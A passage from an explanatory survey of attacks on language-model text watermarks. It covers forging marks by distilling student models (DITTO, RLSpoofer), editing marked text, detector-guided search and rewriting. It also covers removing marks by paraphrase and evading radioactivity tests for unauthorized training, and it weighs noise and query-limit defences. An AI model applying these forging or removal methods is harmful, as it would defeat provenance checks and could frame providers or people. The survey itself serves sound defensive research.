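DE-MARK, which passed the detector nearly every time in the forgery test, needs the most access, and a provider can obstruct it by withholding token probabilities and limiting suspicious series of queries. The 2024 attack, the other method in that test, needs the least access because it uses only ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. A provider can hardly refuse those to paying customers, and the attacker can also use answers that other people have collected. The attack failed almost completely in MarkSec, which is reassuring about weak watermarks, but a provider who raises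 δ to make detection more reliable also gives the attacker a clearer pattern to learn.

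## Training another model to copy the watermark

An attacker can train a second model on a watermarked model's answers and forge the watermark without working out its rule. The second model learns the favoured word choices along with other patterns in the text, and then writes watermarked text by itself. A developer can also produce such a model unintentionally by using a watermarked model's answers as training data.

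### How a student picks up the mark

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Each training step raises the probability that the student assigns to the token that actually comes next in the teacher's text. If a watermark makes "overcast" unusually common after "cold and", the student becomes more likely to produce "overcast" there too. It can learn this without any information about keys or green lists, because the watermark is a statistical pattern in the training text.

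A student model can also learn distortion-free watermarks. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the last h tokens give every candidate token v a number r_v between 0 and 1. The system picks the token with the highest value of r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's own probability for v. If the key gives "overcast" 0.9 and "grey" 0.3 after "cold and", then "overcast" beats "grey" whenever the model gives the two words equal probability. The probabilities stay unchanged only on average over many keys or contexts, so text from a single key repeatedly has the same winner after "cold and", and a student trained on that text can learn the pattern.

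Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, compared two ways of training the student. One uses the teacher's full word probabilities. At each position the training minimises

Σ_v q_v log(q_v / p_v),

where q_v is the marked teacher's probability for token v and p_v is now the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree on every token. The other way uses only text that the teacher has written, and minimises −log p_x, where x is the token that the teacher chose.

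Full probabilities help a student model for the same reason they help an attacker who uses DE-MARK. A single position shows how far the watermark favours each token, while sampled text reveals this only after many repetitions. But outsiders can rarely get full probabilities, and training on them also requires that both models split text into the same tokens. A forger would therefore use sampled text, which any paying customer can collect. Gu and colleagues intended the full-probability method for developers of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off a watermark that depends on special sampling software, so a developer might want to train the watermark into the weights instead.

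### Which watermarks a student can learn

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student, and trained each student on about 164 million tokens. For the text-based method, they used 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each. They then tested new 200-token passages from the students for the watermark. The table gives the median p-value. A passage's p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flags any passage with a p-value below 0.001.

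| Watermark | Context size h | Marked teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
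| Aaronson's scheme | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

How well a student learns the watermark depends most on context size (h), the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. A student reproduces a single fixed green list as strongly as the teacher does, but when the list depends on two preceding tokens, the detector no longer flags the typical passage. When Gu and colleagues trained the student on probabilities for five times as long, the watermark with h = 2 became easier to detect, with the median p-value falling from 0.1 to 0.012, and they saw no sign that learning had levelled off. The student can also be a different kind of model. Pythia 1.4B, which is much smaller than Llama and splits text into tokens differently, learned the green list with h = 1 about as well as Llama did.

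*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why longer contexts make the watermark harder to copy. The researchers trained a student model, Llama-7B, on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs from another model. The student reproduced the watermark's preferences after contexts that were common in the training data, but hardly at all after contexts that made up less than 0.005% of it. With longer contexts, more of the student's output follows token sequences it rarely or never saw in training.

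In their tests with h = 2, a green-list watermark became unmistakable only after the detector had pooled hundreds of thousands of tokens from the student, and SynthID-Text was undetectable even in a million. With h = 3, the green-list watermark was also undetectable in a million tokens.

Fine-tuning, or further training, can remove a learned watermark. Gu and colleagues took student models that had learned a watermark from probabilities and fine-tuned them on ordinary web text. Within 2,500 steps, or about 41 million tokens, the watermark had disappeared from the passages they tested. Changing the settings for sampling words did not remove it, and less random sampling made it stronger.

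To test forgery, the same researchers collected 52,000 answers from a watermarked version of Llama 2-Chat with h = 1 and δ = 2. They discarded the refusals and trained Alpaca-7B, a model with weak safeguards, on the rest. Alpaca then gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while the watermarked Llama gave none. The harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens. A detector with a p-value threshold of 0.001 would have missed more than half of them. Plain imitation produced a weaker watermark than attacks that directly raise the probability of favoured tokens.

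### The trace as evidence of copying

A watermark too faint to detect in a single answer can still be detected in a large sample. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) proposed using this to identify companies that train on a competitor's outputs without permission. They called the detectable trace that watermarked training data leaves in a model "radioactivity", a term borrowed from earlier work on images.

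Their test examines a model rather than a text. If the suspect model's weights are available, the provider proceeds as follows:

1. Generate new watermarked text of the kind that the suspect may have trained on.
2. Feed it through the suspect model and record which token the model predicts at each position.
3. Count how many of the predictions are green, and score each combination of context and token only once.
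4. Leave out any position whose context already occurred earlier in the input.

The last step matters because a language model tends to continue patterns in its input, so even an innocent model will repeat some green choices if the input is watermarked. In a similar test that used only a model's written answers, leaving out these safeguards gave innocent models p-values below 10⁻³⁰ on average, making a false accusation nearly certain.

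Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, varying the share that was watermarked (h = 2, δ = 3). With access to the model's weights, the test for watermarked training data gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the data was watermarked, even though the provider did not know which texts the developer had used. Someone who could only query the model needed about 10% of the data to be watermarked and scored about 600,000 tokens. If the provider had kept a record of its answers to the developer, 1% was enough.

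The trace survived further training better than Gu and colleagues' results might suggest. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The two findings are compatible because a test on thousands of predictions can detect a bias too small to detect in 200 tokens. Fine-tuning can make a student model unusable for forgery and still leave evidence of where its training data came from.

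*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents inheritance as an advantage of Meta's new watermark and extends the test to students that learn from a model's reasoning. But a developer who expects such a test can evade it. Pan and colleagues estimated the watermark's bias from how training had changed the student, then subtracted that bias as the student generated text. This weakened the inherited watermark enough that the test's median p-value was above 0.01 in every setting, and the student kept the abilities it had gained.

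### Inheriting a mark by accident

A model can learn another model's watermark without anyone intending it. Sander and colleagues point out that watermarked text can enter a training set without the developer's knowledge, for instance when people paid to write examples use a chatbot to produce them. A developer may also train on another company's outputs with permission, or download a data set whose origin is unclear.

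The strength of the copied watermark depends on how much of the training data is marked. If only a few per cent is, the trace in a single document is normally too weak for an ordinary detector to find. But if a developer fine-tunes a model entirely on marked answers and the watermark uses a short context, the model's everyday output can carry the teacher's watermark. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with h = 1, the typical 200-token passage from such a student had a p-value of less than one in a million. If someone used the student to write a letter, a detector result could then point to a company whose product that person had never used.

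A stricter threshold would help no more here than against a forger. The result is still good evidence that some model was involved, but Gu and colleagues advise against using watermarks to blame a particular model.

When Gu and colleagues watermarked half of the training text with one key and half with another, the student learned both marks, but each was much weaker than a single mark would have been. With the green-list watermark, the median p-values were 0.01 and 0.03. Pan and colleagues also report that marks from different teachers can collide in one student. A model trained on the output of two companies' chatbots might therefore trigger each company's detector only occasionally.

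Radioactivity has a similar weakness as evidence. It can show that a model was trained on text with a particular watermark, but not that the developer knew about it. Training on text with a forged watermark should leave the same trace.

### DITTO: amplifying what the student learned

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, turned radioactivity into a stronger forging method. They used Pan and colleagues' technique for estimating the inherited preferences, but added the result where Pan and colleagues had subtracted it. The attack has three steps:

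1. Collect answers from the marked model and fine-tune a student on them. The main experiments used 10,000 samples.
2. Run the student and an untouched copy of the same model over the training text, and average the difference between their logits. Do this once over all positions, and again for each short sequence of preceding tokens.
3. Generate text with the untouched copy and add the averaged differences to its logits at every step.

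Averaging separates the watermark from the rest of what the student learned. Training on a text about Portland raises the probability of "Oregon" in some places, but this effect mostly cancels out over thousands of different texts. A preference for "overcast" after "cold and" recurs and remains. For a context c, the extracted signal is

S(c) = d_all + Σ_a w(a) × d_a,

where d_all is the average difference over all positions, d_a is the average after the token sequence a, and the sum runs over the sequences that end the current context. The weight w(a) gives common sequences more influence. The attacker adds α × S(c) to the logits, and α sets the strength of the forgery.

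An and colleagues tested the attack on a green-list watermark with δ = 3 and on SynthID-Text, with 100 test prompts per setting. In the table, "8B to 3B" means that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters imitated one with 8 billion. The percentages are the share of texts flagged at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, with α = 4.5.

| Watermark and task | Models | Unmarked text | Student alone | DITTO |
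|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, book reports | 8B to 3B | 9% | 34% | 70% |
| Green list, book reports | 3B to 1B | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Green list, Dolly prompts | 8B to 3B | 14% | 65% | 76% |
| Green list, Dolly prompts | 3B to 1B | 11% | 44% | 86% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | 8B to 3B | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | 3B to 1B | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| SynthID-Text, Dolly prompts | 8B to 3B | 6% | 43% | 84% |
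| SynthID-Text, Dolly prompts | 3B to 1B | 15% | 38% | 87% |

DITTO clearly strengthens the green-list mark, but some of the forgeries would have passed without any attack, because the detector flagged 6% to 15% of unmarked texts at a setting that should have flagged 1%. The paper is also inconsistent about the 8B to 3B forgeries on prompts from Dolly, a collection of general instructions. It gives 76% in two places and 93% in its main comparison.

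An and colleagues conclude that DITTO has a "universal ability" to learn such patterns, but its results on SynthID-Text were mixed. It succeeded on Dolly prompts and did no better than chance on book reports. They do not report the context size h, and Pan and colleagues' student models showed no trace of SynthID-Text once h reached 2. The success on Dolly prompts is therefore weak evidence that DITTO can copy versions with longer contexts.

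The attack also works across model families, but less effectively. When the small Llama models imitated GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B, the detector flagged 43% to 55% of the forgeries on Dolly prompts.

Raising α makes the forged mark stronger up to a point. For 8B to 3B book reports, the share flagged rose from 26% at α = 2.5 to 70% at 4.5, then fell to 61% at 5. Text quality, as measured by perplexity, did not steadily worsen as α rose, although An and colleagues had expected it to. Perplexity is low when another model can easily predict the text. In the 3B to 1B book reports, it fell from 3.8 to 2.3.

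Perplexity is a weak measure of quality, however, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. One sample forgery, a report on *Great Expectations*, calls the novel an adaptation of a nonexistent fairy tale. Another identifies Ishmael as the captain of the *Pequod*. Small models make such mistakes without any attack, but perplexity would not reveal whether the attack caused more of them. A later study measured meaning directly and got a much less favourable result.

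### RLSpoofer: learning from 100 examples

In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who wants to paraphrase an existing text so that it keeps its meaning and carries the watermark. The attacker trains a model on 100 pairs, each containing an unmarked text of 500 tokens and the marked model's paraphrase of it.

The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each text the attacker's model writes 12 paraphrases. A program compares every paraphrase with both the original and the marked version, and bases a reward on the lower of the two similarity scores. Each token x also earns a reward of its own:

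reward = (1 − p_max) × log(P_marked(x) / P_plain(x)).

Both probabilities come from an ordinary unmarked model. P_plain is the model's probability for x when it paraphrases the original text, and P_marked is its probability for x when it paraphrases the marked version. A paraphraser tends to reuse words from its source, so tokens that the watermark favoured are more likely under P_marked. p_max is the probability of the most likely token when the model paraphrases the original.

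Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.15 given the original and 0.30 given the marked version, and the most likely word has a probability of 0.40. The reward is (1 − 0.40) × log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.42. If the most likely word had a probability of 0.98, the reward would be only 0.014. The attack therefore concentrates on places where several words would fit and leaves numbers and names mostly unchanged. When Huang and colleagues removed the factor that depends on the most likely word, success against one watermark fell from 57% to 36%.

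The training also teaches the model to imitate the marked paraphrases, as ordinary distillation does. Removing this part lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points for the main attacker, Qwen3-4B. Distillation alone on the same 100 pairs almost never produced a successful forgery.

The next table compares the methods with Qwen3-4B as the attacker's model. A forgery counts only if the detector flags it and its similarity in meaning to the original scores above 0.7. Distillation and DITTO learned from 10,000 pairs. EWD and SWEET are green-list schemes; EWD gives less weight to predictable tokens, and SWEET skips them. PF is a distortion-free scheme, and PMark puts its mark in the meaning of sentences.

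| Watermark | Distillation | DITTO | RLSpoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWD | 51% | 56% | 57% |
| SWEET | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| Basic green list | 57% | 37% | 58% |
| Unigram | 28% | 2% | 55% |
| PF | 6% | 4% | 62% |
| PMark | 20–22% | 17% | 36% |

The detector flagged 94% of DITTO's forgeries against EWD, but only 56% also kept the original meaning. With the smallest attacker model, Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 97% and 8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DITTO is designed to write new text rather than to paraphrase. Still, it shows that forging a strong watermark can greatly reduce quality in ways that perplexity does not capture.

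On the green-list schemes, RLSpoofer's main advantage is that it needs a hundredth of the data. All of these schemes used at most one preceding token, which makes them the easiest to learn, and Huang and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text. They also set the balance between the different rewards separately for each watermark and attacker, and appear to have consulted the detector's results on 20 further pairs to do so. An attacker without a detector could not tune the balance this way.

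The 62% success rate against PF is the study's most striking result and its least reliable. Success was 21% with 50 training pairs, about 61% with 100 and 25% with 200, whereas more data steadily improved the attack on EWD and SWEET. A model trained only on SWEET text also fooled the PF detector 47% of the time, even though the two watermarks use different keys and SWEET text therefore contains no information about PF's key. Huang and colleagues suggest that the schemes have overlapping weaknesses. Alternatively, some general feature of the paraphrases, such as repeated phrases, may inflate PF's score, in which case the attack exploits a flaw in the detector and has not learned the watermark.

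### What training costs compared with counting

Counting token frequencies requires no training. The $42 attack by Jovanović and colleagues took 30,000 answers. Gu and colleagues' forger needed 52,000 answers and about two hours on four data-centre processors. DITTO used 10,000 answers, and with only 4,000 it still got 41% of its book reports past the strictest detector setting, compared with 51% with all 10,000. RLSpoofer learned from about 50,000 watermarked tokens, compared with up to 24 million in the 2024 attack, but took an hour and a half on four high-end processors for each watermark.

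An attacker with modest hardware may do better with a frequency-based attack than by fine-tuning a model. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* tested a fine-tuning attack based on Pan and colleagues' work, using two older graphics processors that could train a model of at most 1.3 billion parameters. The attack's forgeries reached an AUC below 0.6, which is close to chance and well below the results of the frequency-based attacks in the same study.

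Even on better hardware, training is not always the stronger method. An and colleagues compared DITTO with a version of DE-MARK that uses only text, without probabilities. On book reports that imitated the 8B model, the detector flagged 94% of DE-MARK's forgeries and 70% of DITTO's, but 10% of those made with the 2024 counting attack.

An attacker who trains a student model on watermarked text does not need to know the details of the scheme, because the student learns whatever regularities are in the text. Attackers who count tokens instead have to know or guess which preceding tokens matter. A small training set also makes the attacker harder to notice. A provider might look into a customer who requests 52,000 answers, but 100 paraphrase requests in an afternoon are ordinary use.

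## Forging by editing or reprocessing marked text

An attacker can also forge a watermark without counting tokens or training a model. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest method, piggyback spoofing. The attacker queries the model once, changes a few words of its answer to make it false or offensive, and presents the result as the model's work.

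### Changing a few words

Suppose a marked passage has 400 tokens, 180 of them green, with γ = 0.25 and h = 3. Chance would produce 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.66, so z = 80/8.66 ≈ 9.2. An attacker who replaces one token may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The replacement can change the colour of that token and of the next three, whose green lists depend on it. Even if all four turn from green to red, the worst case for the attacker, the count drops only to 176 and z to 8.8.

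The average loss is much smaller, at 0.8 green tokens per replacement, because each of the four positions had a 45% chance of being green before the change and has a 25% chance afterwards. This lowers z by about 0.09. A detector with a threshold of z = 4 requires 135 green tokens here. The attacker can replace any 11 tokens and be certain of passing, or replace about 56 scattered tokens and still reach the threshold on average.

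The provider can't recognise the edit from the slightly lower score either. If each token in genuine marked text has a 45% probability of being green, the number of green tokens varies between passages with a standard deviation of about 10, and a single replacement lowers it by at most four.

Pang and colleagues tested forgery by editing on Llama 2 7B with the basic green-list watermark, where h is 1. They generated passages of up to 200 tokens and told GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. After editing, 94% of the passages still scored above z = 4. Of 100 edited passages the researchers read, 92 were fluent and contradicted or misstated the original. In one passage, the early computer ENIAC went from 1,000 times faster than other calculators of its time to 1,000 times slower, and two other facts were made wrong, but z fell only from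 4.93 to 4.36. In a passage about Alan Turing, five changes, including his nationality and year of birth, left z at 5.98.

Attackers can also add words of their own. Suppose that a marked text has l tokens and the attacker inserts s more. With Unigram's single green list, the insertions don't affect the colours of the other tokens. The new tokens are green only as often as chance predicts, so the surplus of green tokens stays the same while the text gets longer. The expected score becomes

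z' = z × √(l / (l + s)),

which stays at or above a threshold T as long as

s / l ≤ (z² − T²) / T².

With z = 9.2 and T = 4, the attacker can add about 4.3 tokens for each original one. The 400-token passage could grow to more than 2,100 tokens and still score above the threshold, although the model wrote less than a fifth of it. The formula is nearly exact for longer contexts too if the attacker adds the new text in one block, because with h = 3 only the three original tokens after the block get new green lists.

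Scattered insertions damage the watermark more, but the attacker can still make many of them. When Pang and colleagues inserted toxic words at random positions, the typical marked text still passed as watermarked after growing by more than 20%, or 40 tokens in a text of 200. This held for the basic scheme, Unigram and a distortion-free watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues. OpenAI's moderation model, which estimates whether a text breaks the company's rules, typically rated the altered texts above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 before the insertions. A longer context (h = 4) reduced the number of toxic words the attacker could insert but made little difference to GPT-4's small edits.

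The attacker depends on what the model will produce, which Huang and colleagues regard as the method's main weakness. Changing a few words can reverse a claim or falsify a date, but turning a harmless essay into detailed instructions for something dangerous takes far more editing. Pang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could plant malicious code in public software under a company's watermark, but this is less plausible because code usually carries only a faint watermark.

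### Surviving edits and vouching for meaning

Providers want a watermark to survive small edits, since otherwise anyone could remove it by changing a few words. Pang and colleagues define this robustness by edit distance, the number of changes that separate two texts. A watermark is robust up to some distance if the detector has only a small chance of missing each text within that distance of a marked one. Some of those texts may say the opposite of the original. Inserting one word can turn "flew" into "really flew" or "never flew", and a detector that tolerates any single insertion accepts both. A more robust watermark therefore lets an attacker change more of the text without removing the mark.

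Experiments show that a watermark can survive a reversal of meaning better than a faithful paraphrase. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, used Llama 3.1 8B to add watermarks to news-like texts, then altered the results in different ways. They measured how well the detector separated the altered texts from unmarked ones:

| Scheme | AUC after a faithful paraphrase | AUC after reversing the sentiment | AUC after inserting hate speech |
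|---|---|---|---|
| Basic green list | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unigram | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The detector responds to how many of the original word choices remain, which has little to do with whether the text keeps its meaning. Someone can turn praise into criticism while leaving most of the words unchanged, whereas a paraphraser preserves the meaning but replaces words throughout.

Lower watermark scores rarely identify altered texts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, tested four watermarks after replacing 5% to 10% of the tokens or reversing the sentiment. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of intact texts, the score identified at most 23% of the altered texts for any scheme, and at most 13% for SynthID-Text. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, tested nine existing schemes against piggyback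 spoofing and found AUCs between 0.38 and 0.58, so the scores were little better than chance.

A provider can't reply that its model would never have written the offending sentence, because, as *DualGuard* points out, models sometimes produce false or harmful statements without any tampering. Later designs are meant to avoid the conflict by adding a second, fragile mark or by tying the watermark to the meaning of the text.

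Defenders of watermarking can object that a watermark is evidence only of word choice, not of content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* takes this position, describing a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have processed the content and warning that someone may have since modified it or combined it with other material. On this reading, the detector is right about the ENIAC passage, because the model chose nearly all of its words.

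This objection is correct about the statistics, but it leaves only a weak claim about where the text came from. The score describes the whole text, so a positive result doesn't establish that the model wrote any particular sentence. In the example with the long insertion, more than four-fifths of the words are the attacker's. The weak claim is good enough for someone filtering machine-written text out of a training set, where a few altered words hardly matter. But it is of little use to a journalist checking whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the attacker may have changed only the number. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark can't prove authenticity by itself.

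### Searching for text that passes

An attacker who can use the detector doesn't have to start from the marked model's text. Pang and colleagues had another model write the forgery and let the detector guide its choice of words:

1. The attacker's model proposes its three most likely next tokens.
2. The attacker submits the text so far with each candidate added, and notes the detector's three scores.
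3. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest score and moves on to the next token.

If half the vocabulary is green, the chance that at least one of three candidates is green is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A forgery of 200 tokens would contain about 175 green tokens, which gives z ≈ 10.6. The attacker does not need to know why one candidate scores higher than another, so the same procedure works on different schemes.

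With Llama 2 7B as the attacker's model, 98% of the forgeries passed for both the basic scheme and Unigram, and 85% for the distortion-free watermark. With the much smaller OPT-1.3B, the figures were 100%, 100% and 93%. The attack took just under three queries per token, or about 590 for a 200-token text. These rates measure only whether the detector accepted the text, not its quality. The distortion-free watermark's detector was also lenient, with a false positive rate of 5%.

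In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, replacing a red final token with a green one raises z by 0.14. A detector that returns the exact score always reveals this difference, while one that returns only yes or no reveals it only if the replacement moves z across the threshold.

Yes-or-no answers still let an attacker search among finished drafts. If each draft passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is

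1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who knows nothing about the watermark has a 63% chance of success after submitting 1,000 unrelated drafts. An attacker with a stolen rule needs far fewer. If 40% of the drafts made with the rule pass the detector, five drafts give a 92% chance of success. This explains why access to a detector helped Jovanović and colleagues so much. They also tried using a rule of thumb instead of the detector to choose the best of their five forgeries, but it did not work consistently.

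Even when a detector gives only yes-or-no answers, attackers can learn how small edits affect the result by first editing a text until it barely passes as watermarked. Losing a single green token then changes the answer, so each query can test one small change. Withholding the score doesn't stop a patient attacker, though it does increase the number of queries needed.

### Noise, query limits and their costs

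Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the detector's score, an idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for hiding the influence of a single item on a published result. The noise must be large compared with the most that one replaced token can change z, which is

Δ = (h + 1) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)).

For the passage of 400 tokens above, Δ is 4/8.66, or 0.46, which is the drop from 9.2 to 8.8 before rounding. Noise that changed with each query would offer little protection, because an attacker could submit the same text many times and average the scores. The proposed detector therefore computes the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same score.

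Noise at four times this scale cut the search attack's success rate on the basic scheme from 98% to 0%, while lowering the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. The attack's success rate fell to around 20% or less in every combination of watermark and model tested.

However, Pang and colleagues tested the defence only against the original attack, which does nothing to work around noise. An attacker could change several tokens at once to produce a difference larger than the noise, though they expect this to require many more queries. Fixed noise could also help a forger who only wants one passing text. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4Δ, or about 1.1 for a 200-token text in the basic scheme, a draft with a true score of 3 would pass a threshold of 4 about one time in five. The forger could make trivial changes until a version passed. Because the noise is fixed, that version would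 pass every later check by the same detector, and an honest user whose text falls on the wrong side of the threshold can't get a different result by asking again.

Query limits address the attack more directly, since a single guided forgery takes hundreds of queries. But a university that checks one essay from each of 600 students sends just as many queries. To distinguish the two, a provider has to look at the texts, because the forger's differ from one another by only a token or two, while the students' essays differ much more. The provider also has to verify users' identities, or the forger can spread the queries over many accounts. Both measures require users to give up some privacy.

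A provider can avoid most of these problems by restricting access, as Anthropic does by limiting its detector to selected organisations. But if a detector flags text by someone without access, that person can't repeat the test or check how leaving out a paragraph changes the result.

### Having the marked model rewrite a person's text

The easiest way to put a genuine watermark on a person's text is to ask the watermarked model to translate or rewrite it. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word, and that its detector can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". People can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, as when communications teams use Claude to clean up, translate or format press releases drafted by people (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026).

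Proofreading leaves a much weaker mark than translation because the model keeps most of the person's words. Let f be the share of tokens that the model chose freely, and assume that 45% of these are green, compared with 25% of the rest. The expected score for a text of L tokens is then

z = 0.2fL / √(0.1875L) ≈ 0.46 × f × √L.

To reach z = 4, the model has to choose 43% of the tokens in a text of 400 tokens, 14% in one of 4,000, and about 4% in one of 40,000. An edit too light to be detected in a letter could therefore trigger the detector if a whole book were edited equally lightly. These figures apply to a green-list watermark of the strength assumed here, and other schemes will have different thresholds.

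Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, measured how strongly existing text is marked when a language model rephrases it. Most of their examples used Aaronson's scheme with h = 2. In one example, a small Llama model rewrote a scene from *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge argues with a ghost. The rewrite had a p-value of 0.000017, low enough for a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to flag it. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, though the model changed Dickens's "undigested bit of beef" to an "undigested morsel of meat" and lost the pun on gravy and grave.

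The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite English Wikipedia passages in 400 to 600 tokens at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 0.8, the typical p-value was 0.015, too high for the same detector to flag. It fell to 0.00015 at 1.0 and to 7 × 10⁻⁹ at 1.2. Length also had a large effect. When a model rewrote 4,000-token Dickens excerpts in smaller pieces, the p-value was around 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

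Larger models generally left weaker marks because they put more probability on a single next word. The effect was clearest in code, where the detector flagged none of the short programs that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote, even at a temperature of 1.4. At the same temperature, the detector flagged 29% of the working programs from the 8-billion-parameter model, but that model broke 29% of all the programs it rewrote. Commercial models may therefore leave a weaker mark on a short rewritten text than the small models in these experiments, although a long translation gives any model many word choices that can carry the mark.

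### Whether rewriting is forgery

A translated text does not meet the usual definition of a forgery, because the marked model generated its exact wording. The detector's result is correct if it is taken to mean that the model chose many of the words, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the model also supplied the ideas. An essay that someone writes in Polish and Claude translates into English may get the same result as an essay written entirely by Claude.

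Intent doesn't settle whether rewritten text is a forgery, because an honest user and a malicious one can produce the same text with the same score. Fernandez and colleagues study rewriting partly as a service to copyright holders, who could mark their own documents and later test whether another company had trained a model on them. An attacker could use the same process to put a provider's mark on their own propaganda. The provider could fairly say that the argument came from someone else, but not that its model had no part in the text. Unlike piggyback spoofing, this method fails if the model refuses to reproduce the offending content.

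*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) describes a related attack that uses rewriting to frame another person. It targets a detector that uses no watermark and instead searches a database of everything the model has written. A teacher, for example, could ask the model to rewrite a student's essay, and the database would store the result. The detector would then flag the student's original because it resembles the stored version. The attack succeeded every time in the paper's experiments.

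Watermarks are less exposed to this attack because only the rewritten version carries the mark. The teacher would have to pass that version off as the student's submission, and the student could respond by producing the original. A student who did use the model to translate or polish an essay is in a harder position, because the mark is genuine and repeating the test will only confirm it. The watermark doesn't show who developed the argument, but drafts, notes or the untranslated text could.

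## Removing a watermark from model text

Someone hiding a model's help wants the text to fail the detector's test, which is the opposite of a forger's goal. The obvious method is to reword the text. How well this works depends largely on how many preceding tokens determine each green list, and on whether the person rewording knows anything about which tokens are green.

### What rewording does to the count

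Because a token's colour depends on the h tokens before it, a position is certain to keep its colour only if its own token and those h tokens all stay. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability p, the share of positions left intact is

(1 − p)^(h+1).

| Tokens replaced | Intact when h = 1 | Intact when h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% |

Where an edit has changed a token or any of the h tokens before it, the token is green only as often as chance predicts. The surplus of green tokens and the expected z-score therefore shrink in proportion to the share of positions left intact. A passage of 400 tokens with 180 green ones and γ = 0.25 has z ≈ 9.2. Replacing a quarter of its tokens lowers z to about 5.2 if h is 1 and to 2.2 if h is 4. To get below a threshold of 3.09, an editor has to replace about 42% of the tokens if h is 1 and 20% if h is 4.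 Against Unigram, whose single green list ignores the context, the figure is 67%.

The formula assumes that every context token matters, as in schemes that hash the sum of the context. Under the "minimum" method, only the token with the smallest hash matters, so a position keeps its green list if that token stays and no replacement has a smaller hash. With four context tokens and a quarter of the text replaced, about 48% of positions keep their colour, twice as many as the formula gives. Paraphrasers also tend to change whole phrases and leave others alone, which keeps more sequences intact than scattered replacements would.

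If 24% of positions are intact, as in the table's worst case, the expected z-score climbs back to 3.09 once the text reaches about 800 tokens. In *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions*, Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) proved more generally that if a paraphraser always leaves at least a fixed share of the original token sequences intact and chooses new words without regard to colour, the chance of escaping detection falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Such rewording weakens the watermark without removing it, so a removal rate is hard to interpret without the length of the texts.

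### Ordinary paraphrasing

Ordinary paraphrasing mostly fails to remove a strong watermark from long texts. Jovanović and colleagues used watermarked Llama models to generate answers of more than 1,000 tokens on average, then paraphrased them with DIPPER and other tools. They counted a removal only if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 no longer flagged the text and its P-SP score, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 0.7, a cut-off also used in earlier work. DIPPER removed the SelfHash watermark from 0% to 3% of the texts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. ChatGPT removed it from 16% to 20%, and five rounds of DIPPER removed it from 12% to 32%.

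Later studies with other watermarks and more lenient detectors found paraphrasing much more effective. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of their internal components. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the marked texts once, the detector flagged 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

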